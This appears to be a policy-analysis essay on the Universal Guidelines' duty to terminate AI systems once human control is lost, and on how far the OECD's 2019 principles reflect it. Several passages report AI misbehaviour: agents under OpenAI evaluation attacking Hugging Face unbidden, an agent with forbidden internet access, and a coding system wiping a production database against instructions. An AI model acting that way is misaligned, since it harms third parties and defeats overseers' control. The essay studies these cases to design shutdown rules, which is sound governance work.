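The European Parliament's resolution comes closest to the popular idea of a kill switch. Members adopted it by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. An annex includes a "licence" under which robot designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*, published after an earlier committee vote, describes the members' purpose as letting people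 turn robots off in emergencies. The licence was part of a set of voluntary codes, and the Parliament did not specify who must use the switch or when.

The same annex also has a rule about stopping research. If an ethics committee judges a robotics study unethical, it should consider withdrawing its approval, and the research should be "suspended or discontinued". The reason for stopping is a breach of ethics, so the rule could apply even if the researchers had complete control of the robot throughout.

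Two months later, the Internet Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2017) recommended an off-switch in firmer language. Under the heading "Humans must be in control", the society wrote that every autonomous system must let a person "interrupt an activity or shutdown the system". It also called for monitoring running systems and updating or correcting them as needed. But someone could follow the recommendation by installing the switch and monitoring the system, without ever using the switch.

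Japan's version was more cautious. Unlike the European and Internet Society provisions on off-switches, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) lists loss of control among the risks of AI. Under its principle of controllability, developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". A comment encourages them to consider whether supervision and countermeasures such as shutdown, disconnection from networks and repairs would be effective. Developers need to do this only "to the extent possible" given the technology. People or "other trustworthy AI systems" could carry out these measures, so a developer could satisfy the principle with one AI system that supervises another. The conference intended the draft as non-binding guidance for discussion at the G7 and the OECD.

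The Asilomar principle on human control concerns the decision to use AI in the first place, and says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Greene told Conn that it wasn't clear what it would mean to violate this, because people have in some sense delegated every decision an AI system makes. Another of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, closer to the coalition's concern, requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly make them more capable or more numerous. None of the 23 principles requires anyone to terminate a system when those measures fail.

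The coalition knew of at least two of these texts, because the memorandum cites the Asilomar principles and Japan's guidelines. It also knew the work of IEEE, which wanted autonomous systems to remain "subordinate to human judgment and control".

*Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) collects 22 sets of principles. In its excerpts from 2017 and 2018, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence accepted a responsibility to keep AI under control, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted safeguards to ensure controllability. The union federation UNI Global Union insisted that legal persons retain control of machines "at all times", and Google promised "appropriate human direction and control". None of the excerpts requires an institution to terminate a system after losing control of it.

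This is good evidence that the termination duty was unusual, though it can't prove the duty was the first. Clarke shortened many of the documents, and the excerpts omit both the Parliament's kill switches and the Internet Society's off-switch, so they could also have omitted a termination clause. Still, the coalition's claim is fairly well supported. Off-switches, human control and the risk of losing it were familiar ideas by October 2018, and the coalition's contribution was to combine them in a rule for when an institution must terminate a system.

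### A four-part test

The comparison suggests a test for whether any other text contains the termination duty. A single rule in the text must name a responsible party, impose a duty on that party, make loss of control the trigger and require the party to end the system. Separate passages supporting human control and recommending off-switches don't together meet the test.

The test concerns a text's wording, regardless of whether the text is legally binding. A plain "must" or "should" counts as a duty, but encouragement to "pay attention" to something doesn't. Ending a system means taking it out of operation, whether or not it is deleted. A text that lets an institution choose between shutdown and repair does not require shutdown.

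| Text | Responsible party | Duty | Loss of control as trigger | Ending the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines | Institution that established the system | To terminate | Yes | Required |
| European Parliament, designers' licence | Designers | To build in kill switches | No | Only made possible |
| Internet Society | None named | To allow interruption or shutdown | No | Only made possible |
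| The Conference toward AI Network Society | Developers | Encouragement only | No, though named as a risk | One option among several |
| Asilomar human-control principle | People in general | To choose what to delegate | No | Not mentioned |

Texts that fail the test may still contain one of three related rules. The differences are easiest to see in a single example, a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first.

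A stop capability is a design requirement. Staff must be able to switch the system off, but the requirement never obliges the hospital to do so. The kill switches in the European Parliament's resolution are an example.

Under a duty to discontinue, the hospital must stop using the system if it breaks a rule or creates a risk, for example by repeatedly placing older patients too far down the queue, whether or not staff could have corrected the system. EPIC's reading of the termination duty in employment amounts to a duty to discontinue. Such a duty can apply to more cases than the termination duty, since many harmful systems are under control, but it is weaker when control is lost, because that loss alone doesn't require a shutdown.

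A withdrawal power lets a public authority, such as a medical device regulator, order the hospital to restrict or withdraw the system. The hospital has no obligation to act until it receives the order, and the regulator may be free not to issue one.

A country could have all three rules and still lack the termination duty. Suppose the hospital's staff find one night that the system no longer accepts corrections, although it has not yet ranked anyone wrongly. They have a switch, but they have found no breach or risk that would trigger the duty to discontinue, and the regulator does not know about the problem. Only the termination duty would require the hospital to shut the system down that night.

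## Can an institution shut down a system it no longer controls?

The twelfth principle requires an institution to terminate a system once human control of it is no longer possible. But switching a system off looks like a way of controlling it, so the duty might apply only when the institution can no longer carry it out, in which case the principle would never require anyone to do anything.

### The impossibility objection

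The objection has four premises:

1. To terminate a system, an institution needs the power to stop it.
2. The power to stop a system is part of human control of it.
3. The duty applies only when human control is no longer possible.
4. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

If a railway's signalling software no longer responds to its staff, the railway still has no duty to terminate it. The duty begins only when human control is gone, and by then the railway can't stop the software, so it has no duty to try. If the railway can still stop the software, some human control remains and the duty hasn't begun.

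The first premise is nearly right, but the railway need not be able to shut the system down itself. It could ask the data centre that runs the software to cut the electricity. The objection still stands, because the published text refers to human control of any kind, which includes control by the data centre's staff.

The second premise has good support. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) review how writers on management and AI use the word "control". They draw on a definition from 1981, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and list shutdown procedures among their examples of human control.

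But the objection works only if losing control means losing all of these powers. A driver whose steering has failed has lost control of the car even if the brakes still work, and we would expect the driver to brake. The railway is in the same position if its staff can't correct the software but can still cut its power.

The third premise depends on the English wording. In the German translation, The Public Voice requires an institution to switch off a system when human control is no longer "gewährleistet", meaning guaranteed or assured. An institution can lose that assurance while it can still switch the system off. The 9 October draft on EPIC's website required termination if the institution "will lose control", which also leaves time to act. Neither version overrides the published English, but the objection fails under both.

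### Layers of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control exists at different levels rather than being all or nothing, so people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. One group can also lose control of a situation while another keeps it.

Control over an AI system includes control over its conduct, its permissions and its hardware. For example, a company might use AI to order supplies. If staff tell the system to stop buying from a certain firm and it carries on, they have lost control of its conduct. They can still revoke its permissions by cancelling its payment card and passwords, and they can turn off the server. If the duty to terminate the system applies when the company can no longer direct or correct its conduct, the company can fulfil that duty through its control of the permissions and hardware.

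Cancelling the system's permissions might not be enough by itself, because the system would still be running, but it would limit the damage while the company shut down the server. A "stop" command that works only if the system obeys it adds no extra layer of protection, because it is likely to fail when other instructions do.

The layers can also fail together. If the company had given the ordering system permission to rent computing power, copies might be running on other people's machines. Turning off the company's own server would then not end the system. The objection is right about a system that nobody can stop at any layer, but institutions may still be able to perform the duty in less extreme cases.

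### Keeping the means to stop

To terminate a system after losing control of its conduct, an institution must still have a way to stop it. The duty to terminate therefore implies an earlier duty to keep at least one means of stopping the system that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation.

The guidelines do not state this earlier duty outright, but the explanatory memorandum supports it. In the memorandum, The Public Voice says one purpose of the guidelines is to ensure that people "retain control over the systems they create". An institution that deploys a system with no working off switch has already given up part of that control. For systems that direct physical devices, the public safety obligation also supports the duty, since it requires safety controls. For other software, the duty is implied only by the memorandum, so a legislature would do better to write it into the law.

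The earlier duty would also cover a system that nobody ever controlled. Chin and colleagues mention an argument that people can't lose control if they never had it. An institution could similarly argue that "no longer possible" doesn't apply to a system it never controlled, but it would have breached the earlier duty by starting the system.

The institution would have to test the switch, decide who may use it, and limit what the system can reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the research organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They expect occasional malfunctions even in systems whose goals match those of their developers, so an institution needs a way to stop even a system it trusts.

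### Responsibility for an impossible task

Philosophers usually express the fourth premise as "ought implies can". It is plausible as a rule about what to do now, because telling a railway to press a switch that doesn't work is pointless, but less plausible as a rule about responsibility afterwards. For example, borrowers who gamble away a loan still owe the money even if they can't repay it.

A railway that removes an AI system's cut-off switch to save money is at fault for the harm that follows, even though it can no longer stop the system when the harm occurs. Excusing it would put it in a better legal position than a railway that kept the switch and used it too late.

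A harder case is a railway that installed two independent switches, tested both, and lost them in an accident nobody could have foreseen. The railway doesn't seem to deserve blame. A legislature could still make it pay, as many legal systems do with people who keep dangerous animals, on the principle that whoever chooses to run a risk should bear its cost.

On this reply, the duty can still be a basis for liability, but liability doesn't stop the trains. Manheim and Homewood classify liability as oversight after the event, which they consider insufficient to prevent a loss of control. Compensation also requires an institution that can pay and victims who are alive to claim it. The coalition proposed no liability rule, so the reply applies only to a law that could be based on the duty, not to the guidelines themselves.

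### What counts as losing control

How often an institution could perform the duty depends heavily on the definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues collected widely differing definitions. In one, from the Gladstone Action Plan, a system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Under that definition, the impossibility objection is correct, because anyone who could terminate the system would not have lost control of it.

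Two other definitions came out of long consultations among governments, companies and researchers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", a company can lose control under this definition and still be able to shut the model down. The *International AI Safety Report* instead describes systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

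Stix and colleagues compare the two definitions using the case of an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being told to change nothing. The EU definition covers this case, since nobody could reliably direct the system. The report's definition doesn't, since it was easy to regain control.

The EU wording is a better starting point for a workable rule, although the termination duty's phrase "no longer possible" is closer to the report's definition. The duty should apply when an institution can no longer reliably direct or correct a system. A single mistake would not trigger it if staff could correct the fault.

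Stix and colleagues also rank losses of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They drew 40 scenarios of lost control from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then proposed three degrees of lost control, whose boundaries they describe as inexact. The lowest, "Deviation", has an upper limit of about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance.

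| Degree | What happens | Does the duty apply? | Can the institution perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Only if the institution can't reliably direct or correct the system | Usually |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Yes | Often, though perhaps only with help and at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and maximally severe harm, such as human extinction | Yes | No |

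The duty is most useful at the first degree and early in the second. An institution that can't correct its system should shut it down while the damage is still small, because a Deviation may become much harder to contain if the institution waits. At the third degree, the impossibility objection succeeds, and only the earlier duty to keep a means of stopping the system could have helped.

The degrees are only a rough guide to whether an institution can perform the duty. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, but an expensive failure can be easy to stop. A trading program might lose $2 billion in ten minutes and still shut down at the press of a button. They also divide persistence into the difficulty of preventing further unintended actions by the system and the difficulty of interrupting the harm it has already begun. Termination addresses only the first.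 Shutting down the trading program stops its orders but may not calm a market already in a panic.

Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight makes it clearer when the termination duty applies. In their account, people exercise control before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterward or at the level of policy, and includes finding and correcting failures. A city that reviews last month's benefit decisions has oversight, but it has control only if it sets effective limits in advance or someone can block a wrong payment before it goes out. If the city loses those powers, its monthly review doesn't exempt it from the duty to terminate the system.

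The city would need oversight as well as an off switch, because someone has to notice that it has lost control of the system. Manheim and Homewood list the "ability to identify loss-of-control" among the conditions for human control, and slow detection among the ways that control fails.

### When stopping does more harm

Even an institution with a working off switch may have a good reason not to use it at once, as with the hospital ventilators. A power company that turns off the software balancing its grid may cause the blackout it wants to prevent.

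In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses software to set the drug doses of 40 patients, and one evening the software stops accepting corrections. The doses have been right so far, but staff estimate a 1 per cent chance each hour that the software will begin giving dangerous doses, which would seriously injure ten patients. Each hour of operation therefore adds an expected 0.1 serious injuries (1 per cent of ten).

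The hospital has three options:

- **Run on.** A replacement system will be ready in four hours and can take over without a gap. Running the old software until then means 0.4 expected injuries.
- **Stop at once.** The nurses on duty would have to take over all 40 patients by hand. Staff expect 0.6 injuries from errors and delays.
- **Stop in stages.** Extra nurses move the patients to separate pumps at a steady pace over three hours. Staff expect 0.1 injuries from the changeover. On average, half the patients are still exposed to the software during those hours, which adds 0.15 (three hours at half of 0.1), for a total of 0.25.

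If the hospital can only keep the system running or stop it at once, a rule that weighs the harms favors keeping it running. A categorical duty to stop immediately would cause an extra 0.2 expected injuries. Both rules require stopping if the replacement will take more than six hours, because keeping the system running would then cause more than 0.6 expected injuries.

The weighing rule is only as good as the estimate of the hourly risk, which is hard to make for a system that has stopped responding normally. The hospital may also have reasons to underestimate it, such as avoiding the embarrassment of a shutdown. With a higher risk, the best choice changes:

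| Hourly chance of dangerous doses | Run on for four hours | Stop in stages | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 3 per cent | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 5 per cent | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.6 |

The totals are sums of the hourly risks, so they are slightly overstated at higher risks. The staged shutdown is the best option at 1 and 3 per cent, but stopping at once does the least harm above about 3.3 per cent.

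A sensible version of the duty would therefore always require a shutdown but allow flexibility in how it is done. The hospital would have to begin the shutdown immediately and finish it by the safest route, but it could not leave the software running indefinitely because things seemed to be going well. This fits the published principle, which sets no deadline. The duty would also need a time limit, preferably one that someone outside the hospital can check, because a shutdown done in stages might otherwise never be finished.

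Preparation can make a shutdown much safer. Manheim and Homewood describe infusion pumps with fixed ranges for dose and flow rate. If the hospital's pumps refused any dose outside a safe range, faulty software could do less harm during a staged shutdown. The hospital could also keep enough separate pumps and trained staff to take over by hand. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. With these preparations, the hospital would still have that kind of control over its patients' care after losing control of its software. A power company could similarly train operators to take over its grid one region at a time.

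A fallback can stop being safe when circumstances change. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This depends on someone noticing, which may not happen if the car is making deliveries with nobody inside.

A staged shutdown is also unsuitable for a system that is already doing damage, because it gives the system more time to do it. The hospital can take three hours because its software is still giving the right doses. If the software were giving dangerous doses, the nurses should disconnect it immediately and manage without it as best they could.

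### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give the dates that matter for the termination duty:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
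|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert from OpenAI's own monitoring leads it to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' involvement and blocks the evaluation from running |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | By this date, staff report all work with the main model's family shut down |
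| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had found |

OpenAI could use the impossibility objection as a defence, arguing that it never lost control in the sense of the published principle because it could stop the evaluations and did so soon after the alert. But by that reasoning, the duty would never have applied to any institution that successfully terminated a system.

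OpenAI more plausibly lost control of the agents' conduct but kept control of its hardware. OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", and nobody there could correct an attack they didn't know about. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. OpenAI failed at sensing but could still intervene. The answer is even easier under the German wording, because human control was plainly not assured.

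The attack was probably a Deviation in Stix and colleagues' terms, because Hugging Face contained it within days and the next degree begins at losses of about $1.4 billion. An institution can perform the duty in a case like this. OpenAI also had no patients or power grid to protect, so it had little reason to stop the evaluations in stages.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it did most of what the duty would require. It kept the main model's files in restricted storage, which is consistent with taking a system out of operation without deleting it. How quickly it complied depends on what counts as "the system". It stopped the evaluations within about a day of the alert but took six days to stop all training and use of the main model. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sold, had also taken part. If the system was the model, the duty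 would have covered the commercial version too. It makes more sense to treat the agents in the evaluations as the system, in which case OpenAI could keep selling the model.

OpenAI also paused work on models that had not attacked anyone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The termination duty doesn't require these pauses, because OpenAI had not lost control of the models. The company paused as a precaution while it improved its security and monitoring, which is closer to the draft's concern with control that an institution is about to lose.

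Eight days passed between the start of the attack and the alert, so the main delay was in detection. For much of that time, Hugging Face knew about the attack, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and it did not know they were responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, and it ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alert came two days later, from activity on OpenAI's own systems.

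A team at OpenAI noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what was happening, and evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this delay its headline. A duty that began only when senior managers understood the problem would reward a company for poor internal communication. The institution should be treated as knowing what its staff and monitoring systems have found, and it should be required to look for signs of lost control. Outsiders harmed by a system also need a quick way to reach whoever can stop it.

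OpenAI has since adopted a rule that supplies much of what the coalition left out. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies who decides, sets a deadline and makes stopping the default when the facts are uncertain. However, it covers suspected security violations rather than every loss of control, and OpenAI can change it because it is a company policy. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

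Stopping a system on suspicion will sometimes interrupt harmless work. OpenAI acknowledges that the automatic safeguards on its Astra model may halt legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity, so users of some products can review a paused action before it continues. A false alarm of this kind usually causes a delay, but in a hospital, patients could die. A 30-minute default would be safe there only if nurses were ready to take over.

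## What did the coalition win at the OECD in 2019?

OpenAI wrote its stopping rule for itself after an attack, whereas the Public Voice coalition wanted governments to agree on a duty to terminate in advance. Its best early chance was at the OECD, which was already preparing AI principles when the Universal Guidelines came out. The OECD AI Principles, adopted in May 2019, cover most of the same subjects as the guidelines, usually in weaker terms, and include one phrase that probably came from the coalition. The OECD principles do not include the termination duty, which the coalition barely mentioned in its public appeals to the OECD.

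### How the OECD wrote its principles

The OECD was interested in AI before the guidelines existed. In *AI at the OECD*, the OECD director Wyckoff (2019) dates that interest from a meeting of G7 ministers in Japan in April 2016. In May 2018 the committee on digital economy policy agreed to form a group of experts. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the experts were to propose principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The committee therefore wanted people to use AI more as well as more safely.

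The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. National delegations supplied 31 and the European Commission two. Business had four seats, two of them held by IBM and Microsoft staff, while the trade unions had two and the Internet's technical community had one. CSISAC, the civil-society council, had two, held by Rotenberg and its secretary, Suso Baleato. The other 13 members were invited, including people from DeepMind and OpenAI, and Pam Dixon, the founder of the World Privacy Forum. Civil society held only four of the 55 seats, counting Dixon and one other invited expert, whose organisation the OECD labelled as civil society.

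The experts met four times. According to World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; participant* (2018), the first meeting was in Paris on 24–25 September 2018, and the group would already be discussing a framework of principles. They met again in Paris in November, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February.

Governments then took over. The committee turned the experts' final document into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. Dixon, who attended for the World Privacy Forum, put the approval at about 4 p.m. on the second day. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level on 22 May. According to the OECD's announcement, which CSISAC (2019) reposted, 42 countries signed up to it: the 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica,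 Peru and Romania.

The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre with two people in the expert group, also says that the experts made proposals and the OECD then reviewed and developed them. Anyone who persuaded the experts to include a termination duty would still have had to get it past the committee and the Council.

### What the coalition asked for

Civil society was pressing the OECD on AI before the guidelines existed. In October 2017, Rotenberg attended an OECD conference on AI, which CSISAC (2017) reported under a headline about algorithmic transparency and democratic accountability. The council was still asking for accountability and algorithmic transparency in April 2018, according to CSISAC's *2018* (2018), a collection of its news notices.

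On 17 October 2018, CSISAC announced that it planned to propose the Universal Guidelines to the OECD as a reference. It described them as guidelines about AI decisions that affect individuals, intended to ensure that "humans and not machines determine our future", and did not mention terminating AI systems.

A month later, on 19 November, Rotenberg addressed the OECD's Global Strategy Group, a gathering of senior officials from member countries, in Paris. He presented the guidelines as civil society's "red lines" but said he would not go through them all. He told the officials that many were familiar because they followed the goals of fairness, accountability and transparency. Others, he said, dealt with particular challenges of AI, and he cited the need to prevent secret profiles and the need to terminate systems that people can no longer control.

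That half-sentence is the coalition's only known public mention of the termination duty to the OECD in 2018 or 2019. Rotenberg didn't explain why the duty was necessary or suggest how governments might word it. He immediately turned to the ban on unitary scoring, which he called "perhaps the most important principle", and gave it two paragraphs. His warning that AI systems would become harder to control as more organisations adopted them would have been a good argument for the termination duty, but he used it to support the ban on scoring.

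Formally, he wanted the whole set. EPIC summarised the speech as a call for member countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines, which matched what the signatories had endorsed. But this call left officials free to take the principles they already liked and gave them no particular reason to take the twelfth.

On 11 March 2019, at an OECD summit in Paris, Rotenberg called for a "bold" framework that would protect fundamental rights. EPIC's short report of the speech mentions CSISAC's promotion of the guidelines but no individual principle. The speech came too late to have much effect on the wording, since the experts had finished their work in February and the committee was to meet three days later.

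The coalition may have asked for more in private. CSISAC circulates draft OECD papers among civil-society experts and submits its assessments to the committees, and Rotenberg could have argued for a termination duty at any of the expert group's meetings. No published submission or minute shows that he did. The coalition's later statements don't suggest that termination was a priority either. In its newsletter after the adoption, EPIC listed the aims of the guidelines as reducing bias, making digital globalisation inclusive, basing policy on evidence, promoting safety and rebuilding trust in institutions. CSISAC's *AI Challenges Need to be Addressed* (2020) reports that Rotenberg brought up the guidelines again at the launch of the OECD's AI observatory and stressed fairness, accountability and transparency. He touched on human control only at the end, with a line from Thomas Edison about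 controlling with our minds what we create with our hands.

### The twelve principles in the OECD text

The Recommendation has five principles for "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate it. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and training for workers. The table compares the whole text with the Universal Guidelines.

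| Universal Guidelines | OECD Recommendation of 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right to transparency | People harmed by an outcome should be able to challenge it, with plain information on the factors and logic behind it | Close, with more qualifications |
| Right to human determination | "Capacity for human determination" is one example of a safeguard | Weaker |
| Identification | People should know when they are dealing with AI, but not necessarily who is responsible for it | Mostly absent |
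| Fairness | AI actors should respect fairness and non-discrimination, and manage the risk of bias | Weaker |
| Assessment and accountability | AI actors should manage risks continuously and be accountable, but deployment does not depend on an evaluation | Weaker |
| Accuracy, reliability and validity | Systems should "function appropriately" | Weaker |
| Data quality | AI actors should be able to trace datasets, with no general standard of quality | Weaker |
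| Public safety | Systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk" | Match, with a wider scope |
| Cybersecurity | Systems should be secure throughout their lives | Match |
| Ban on secret profiling | No ban | Absent |
| Ban on unitary scoring | No ban | Absent |
| Termination duty | No duty | Absent |

The OECD weakened the principles by using "should" where the coalition mostly wrote "must", and by adding qualifiers. For example, AI actors should provide information that is "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". A bank with a very complex credit model could argue that the state of the art doesn't allow a better explanation, whereas the coalition insisted that an explanation must be possible.

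The OECD went further in a few respects. The coalition gave people a right to know the basis of a decision but no means of contesting it, while the OECD calls for the information so that people can challenge the outcome. The OECD's safety principle also covers software that controls no physical device, unlike the coalition's.

The OECD left out the three principles that Rotenberg had set apart in November, which were the prohibitions on secret profiling and unitary scoring and the duty to terminate. It accepted versions of most of the principles he called familiar. Nobody has published a reason for the omission, but the Recommendation doesn't ban any particular use of AI, and its preamble expresses a wish to preserve "economic incentives to innovate". The governments may therefore have had no special objection to the termination duty, and may simply have preferred general aims to rules about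 what an institution must do in a given situation, especially in a text that they wanted to keep flexible as the technology changed.

Japan's 2017 draft guidelines had contained milder language on shutdown, listing it among the measures for developers to consider. Japan had two academics in the expert group, but none of that language reached the final text.

### The retirement of a system

The OECD mentions retiring an AI system only in a definition, which divides a system's life into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The OECD adds that the decision to retire a system "may occur at any point" during operation and monitoring.

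This fails most of the four-part test for the termination duty. The OECD doesn't say who decides, and "may" here expresses a possibility, not an obligation. The definition also has no trigger. A bank that replaces its loan software with a cheaper product has retired a system in the OECD's sense, even if it never had trouble controlling the old one.

With some effort, a reader could still infer a duty to terminate from the safety principle. Under that principle, AI systems should not pose an unreasonable safety risk at any point in their lifecycle, and AI actors should manage risks in every phase. Suppose a water company's software sets the chlorine dose and no longer accepts corrections. If the risk to customers is unreasonable and the company can't reduce it any other way, it has to take the software out of service to comply.

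That argument is sound, but it only supports a duty to discontinue the software when the risk is unacceptable. If the doses have stayed correct and a separate valve limits how much chlorine can enter the water, the company could reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable and leave the software running. The termination duty, on its most workable reading, would still require the company to shut the software down because nobody can correct it.

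The OECD also wrote that AI actors should manage risks according to "their ability to act". It presumably meant to divide the work sensibly, since a hospital that rents a model can't retrain it. But a company that had lost the ability to stop its system could cite the same words as an excuse, and the OECD's wording doesn't exclude this. The coalition's principle at least implies that the company already had a duty to keep a means of stopping the system. The Recommendation itself uses a form of the word "control" only where it encourages governments to provide a "controlled environment" for testing.

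### "Capacity for human determination"

For the coalition's supporters, the most interesting phrase in the Recommendation is "capacity for human determination", which is nearly the name of the coalition's second right, the Right to Human Determination. The phrase appears in principle 1.2, on human-centred values and fairness, as an example of the safeguards AI actors should implement to respect human rights and democratic values.

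If software refuses a woman's loan application, the guidelines give her a right to a final decision made by a person. The OECD text gives her no such right, because its principle is about what the bank should do. The bank needs only the capacity for a human decision, and an employee who could overrule the software but never did would be enough. Human determination is also only one example of a safeguard, so the bank might choose another, such as regular checks for bias.

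The coalition gave up less here than the comparison suggests, though, because its own memorandum had already relaxed the right for autonomous vehicles. The OECD's phrase "appropriate to the context" leaves room to relax it for loans as well as cars.

Because the phrase appears in a principle about rights, it more naturally refers to a decision about a person. Read broadly, it could also cover the power to stop a system, since people who can determine what a system does can presumably also halt it. Even then, it would cover only the capability to stop a system. By the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the wording had changed to "capacity for human agency and oversight".

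### Did the coalition influence the text?

CSISAC's *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), published on the day the OECD adopted the principles, claims that civil-society groups working through the council "played a key role" in developing them, "as did the EPIC Public Voice project". EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) repeats the sentence almost word for word two days later. The two organisations have close ties, so the second statement does not independently support the first, and both were taking credit for their own work.

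Four kinds of evidence would help to test it:

- **Shared wording.** The official text has a distinctive phrase from the guidelines.
- **Timing.** The coalition had written the phrase before the officials settled their text.
- **A named source.** An official document, or someone who drafted it, credits the guidelines.
- **No likelier source.** The phrase was not already common in law or in other statements on AI.

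A named source would be the most convincing evidence. Shared wording is much weaker evidence if both sides could have copied it from elsewhere, and timing alone proves very little because so many organisations were writing about the same subject that year.

Rotenberg or someone close to him likely supplied the OECD's phrase "human determination", but nobody on the OECD's side has confirmed this. No likelier source is known. The GDPR gives people a right to "human intervention" in automated decisions, and the earlier AI texts from IEEE, Google and the unions refer to human control, judgment or direction. The timing doesn't settle where the phrase began. The Public Voice already had the right to human determination in its draft of 9 October 2018, two weeks after the first of the expert group's four meetings and before the other three. Rotenberg was a member of the group and helped to draft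 the guidelines, so either text could have taken the phrase from the other.

A second, less noticed parallel concerns transparency. The coalition wanted people to have access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind a decision, and the OECD used very similar words, referring to information on "the factors, and the logic". Both texts may have drawn on privacy law. European data protection law had long required organisations to explain the "logic" of automated decisions, and the coalition itself traced its transparency principle to privacy laws. But both texts also pair "logic" with "factors", which makes it plausible that the OECD borrowed some of the coalition's wording.

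The broader values of fairness, accountability and transparency don't show what the coalition won, because they had many supporters by 2018. Several of those supporters had seats in the OECD's expert group. The European Commission, for instance, had two, and its own expert group was working on ethics guidelines.

Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation co-moderated the subgroup on the AI lifecycle, and EPIC had explained the termination duty to the foundation in October 2018. This is weak evidence that the coalition influenced the sentence on retiring a system, because engineers commonly treat retirement as the last stage in any product's life and did not need the coalition to suggest it.

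No official document credits the Universal Guidelines. In the preamble, the OECD names eight of its own earlier instruments, including its privacy and cryptography guidelines, but refers to outside work only as taking place in "governmental and non-governmental fora". CSISAC may have proposed the Universal Guidelines as a reference, but the preamble shows no sign of it. In its summary of *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, the published deliberations of the expert group, the OECD credits the experts collectively. It writes that their work "informed" the draft, and singles out the definition of an AI system and the description of its lifecycle. Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions the guidelines and the OECD's adoption side by side, but doesn't claim that one text led to the other. It adds that Garry Kasparov, who signed the guidelines,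 had helped to launch the OECD's work on AI.

The OECD's records therefore confirm that civil society took part, and the coalition's members had good access. Whether their role was "key" depends on what they are compared with. Four people out of 55 could have been very persuasive, and Dixon, one of the four, called the final text "strong" and praised its protections for human rights and privacy. But the evidence that they affected the wording is limited to one phrase they probably influenced and another they plausibly did, neither of which requires anyone to stop a system.

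### From the OECD to the G20

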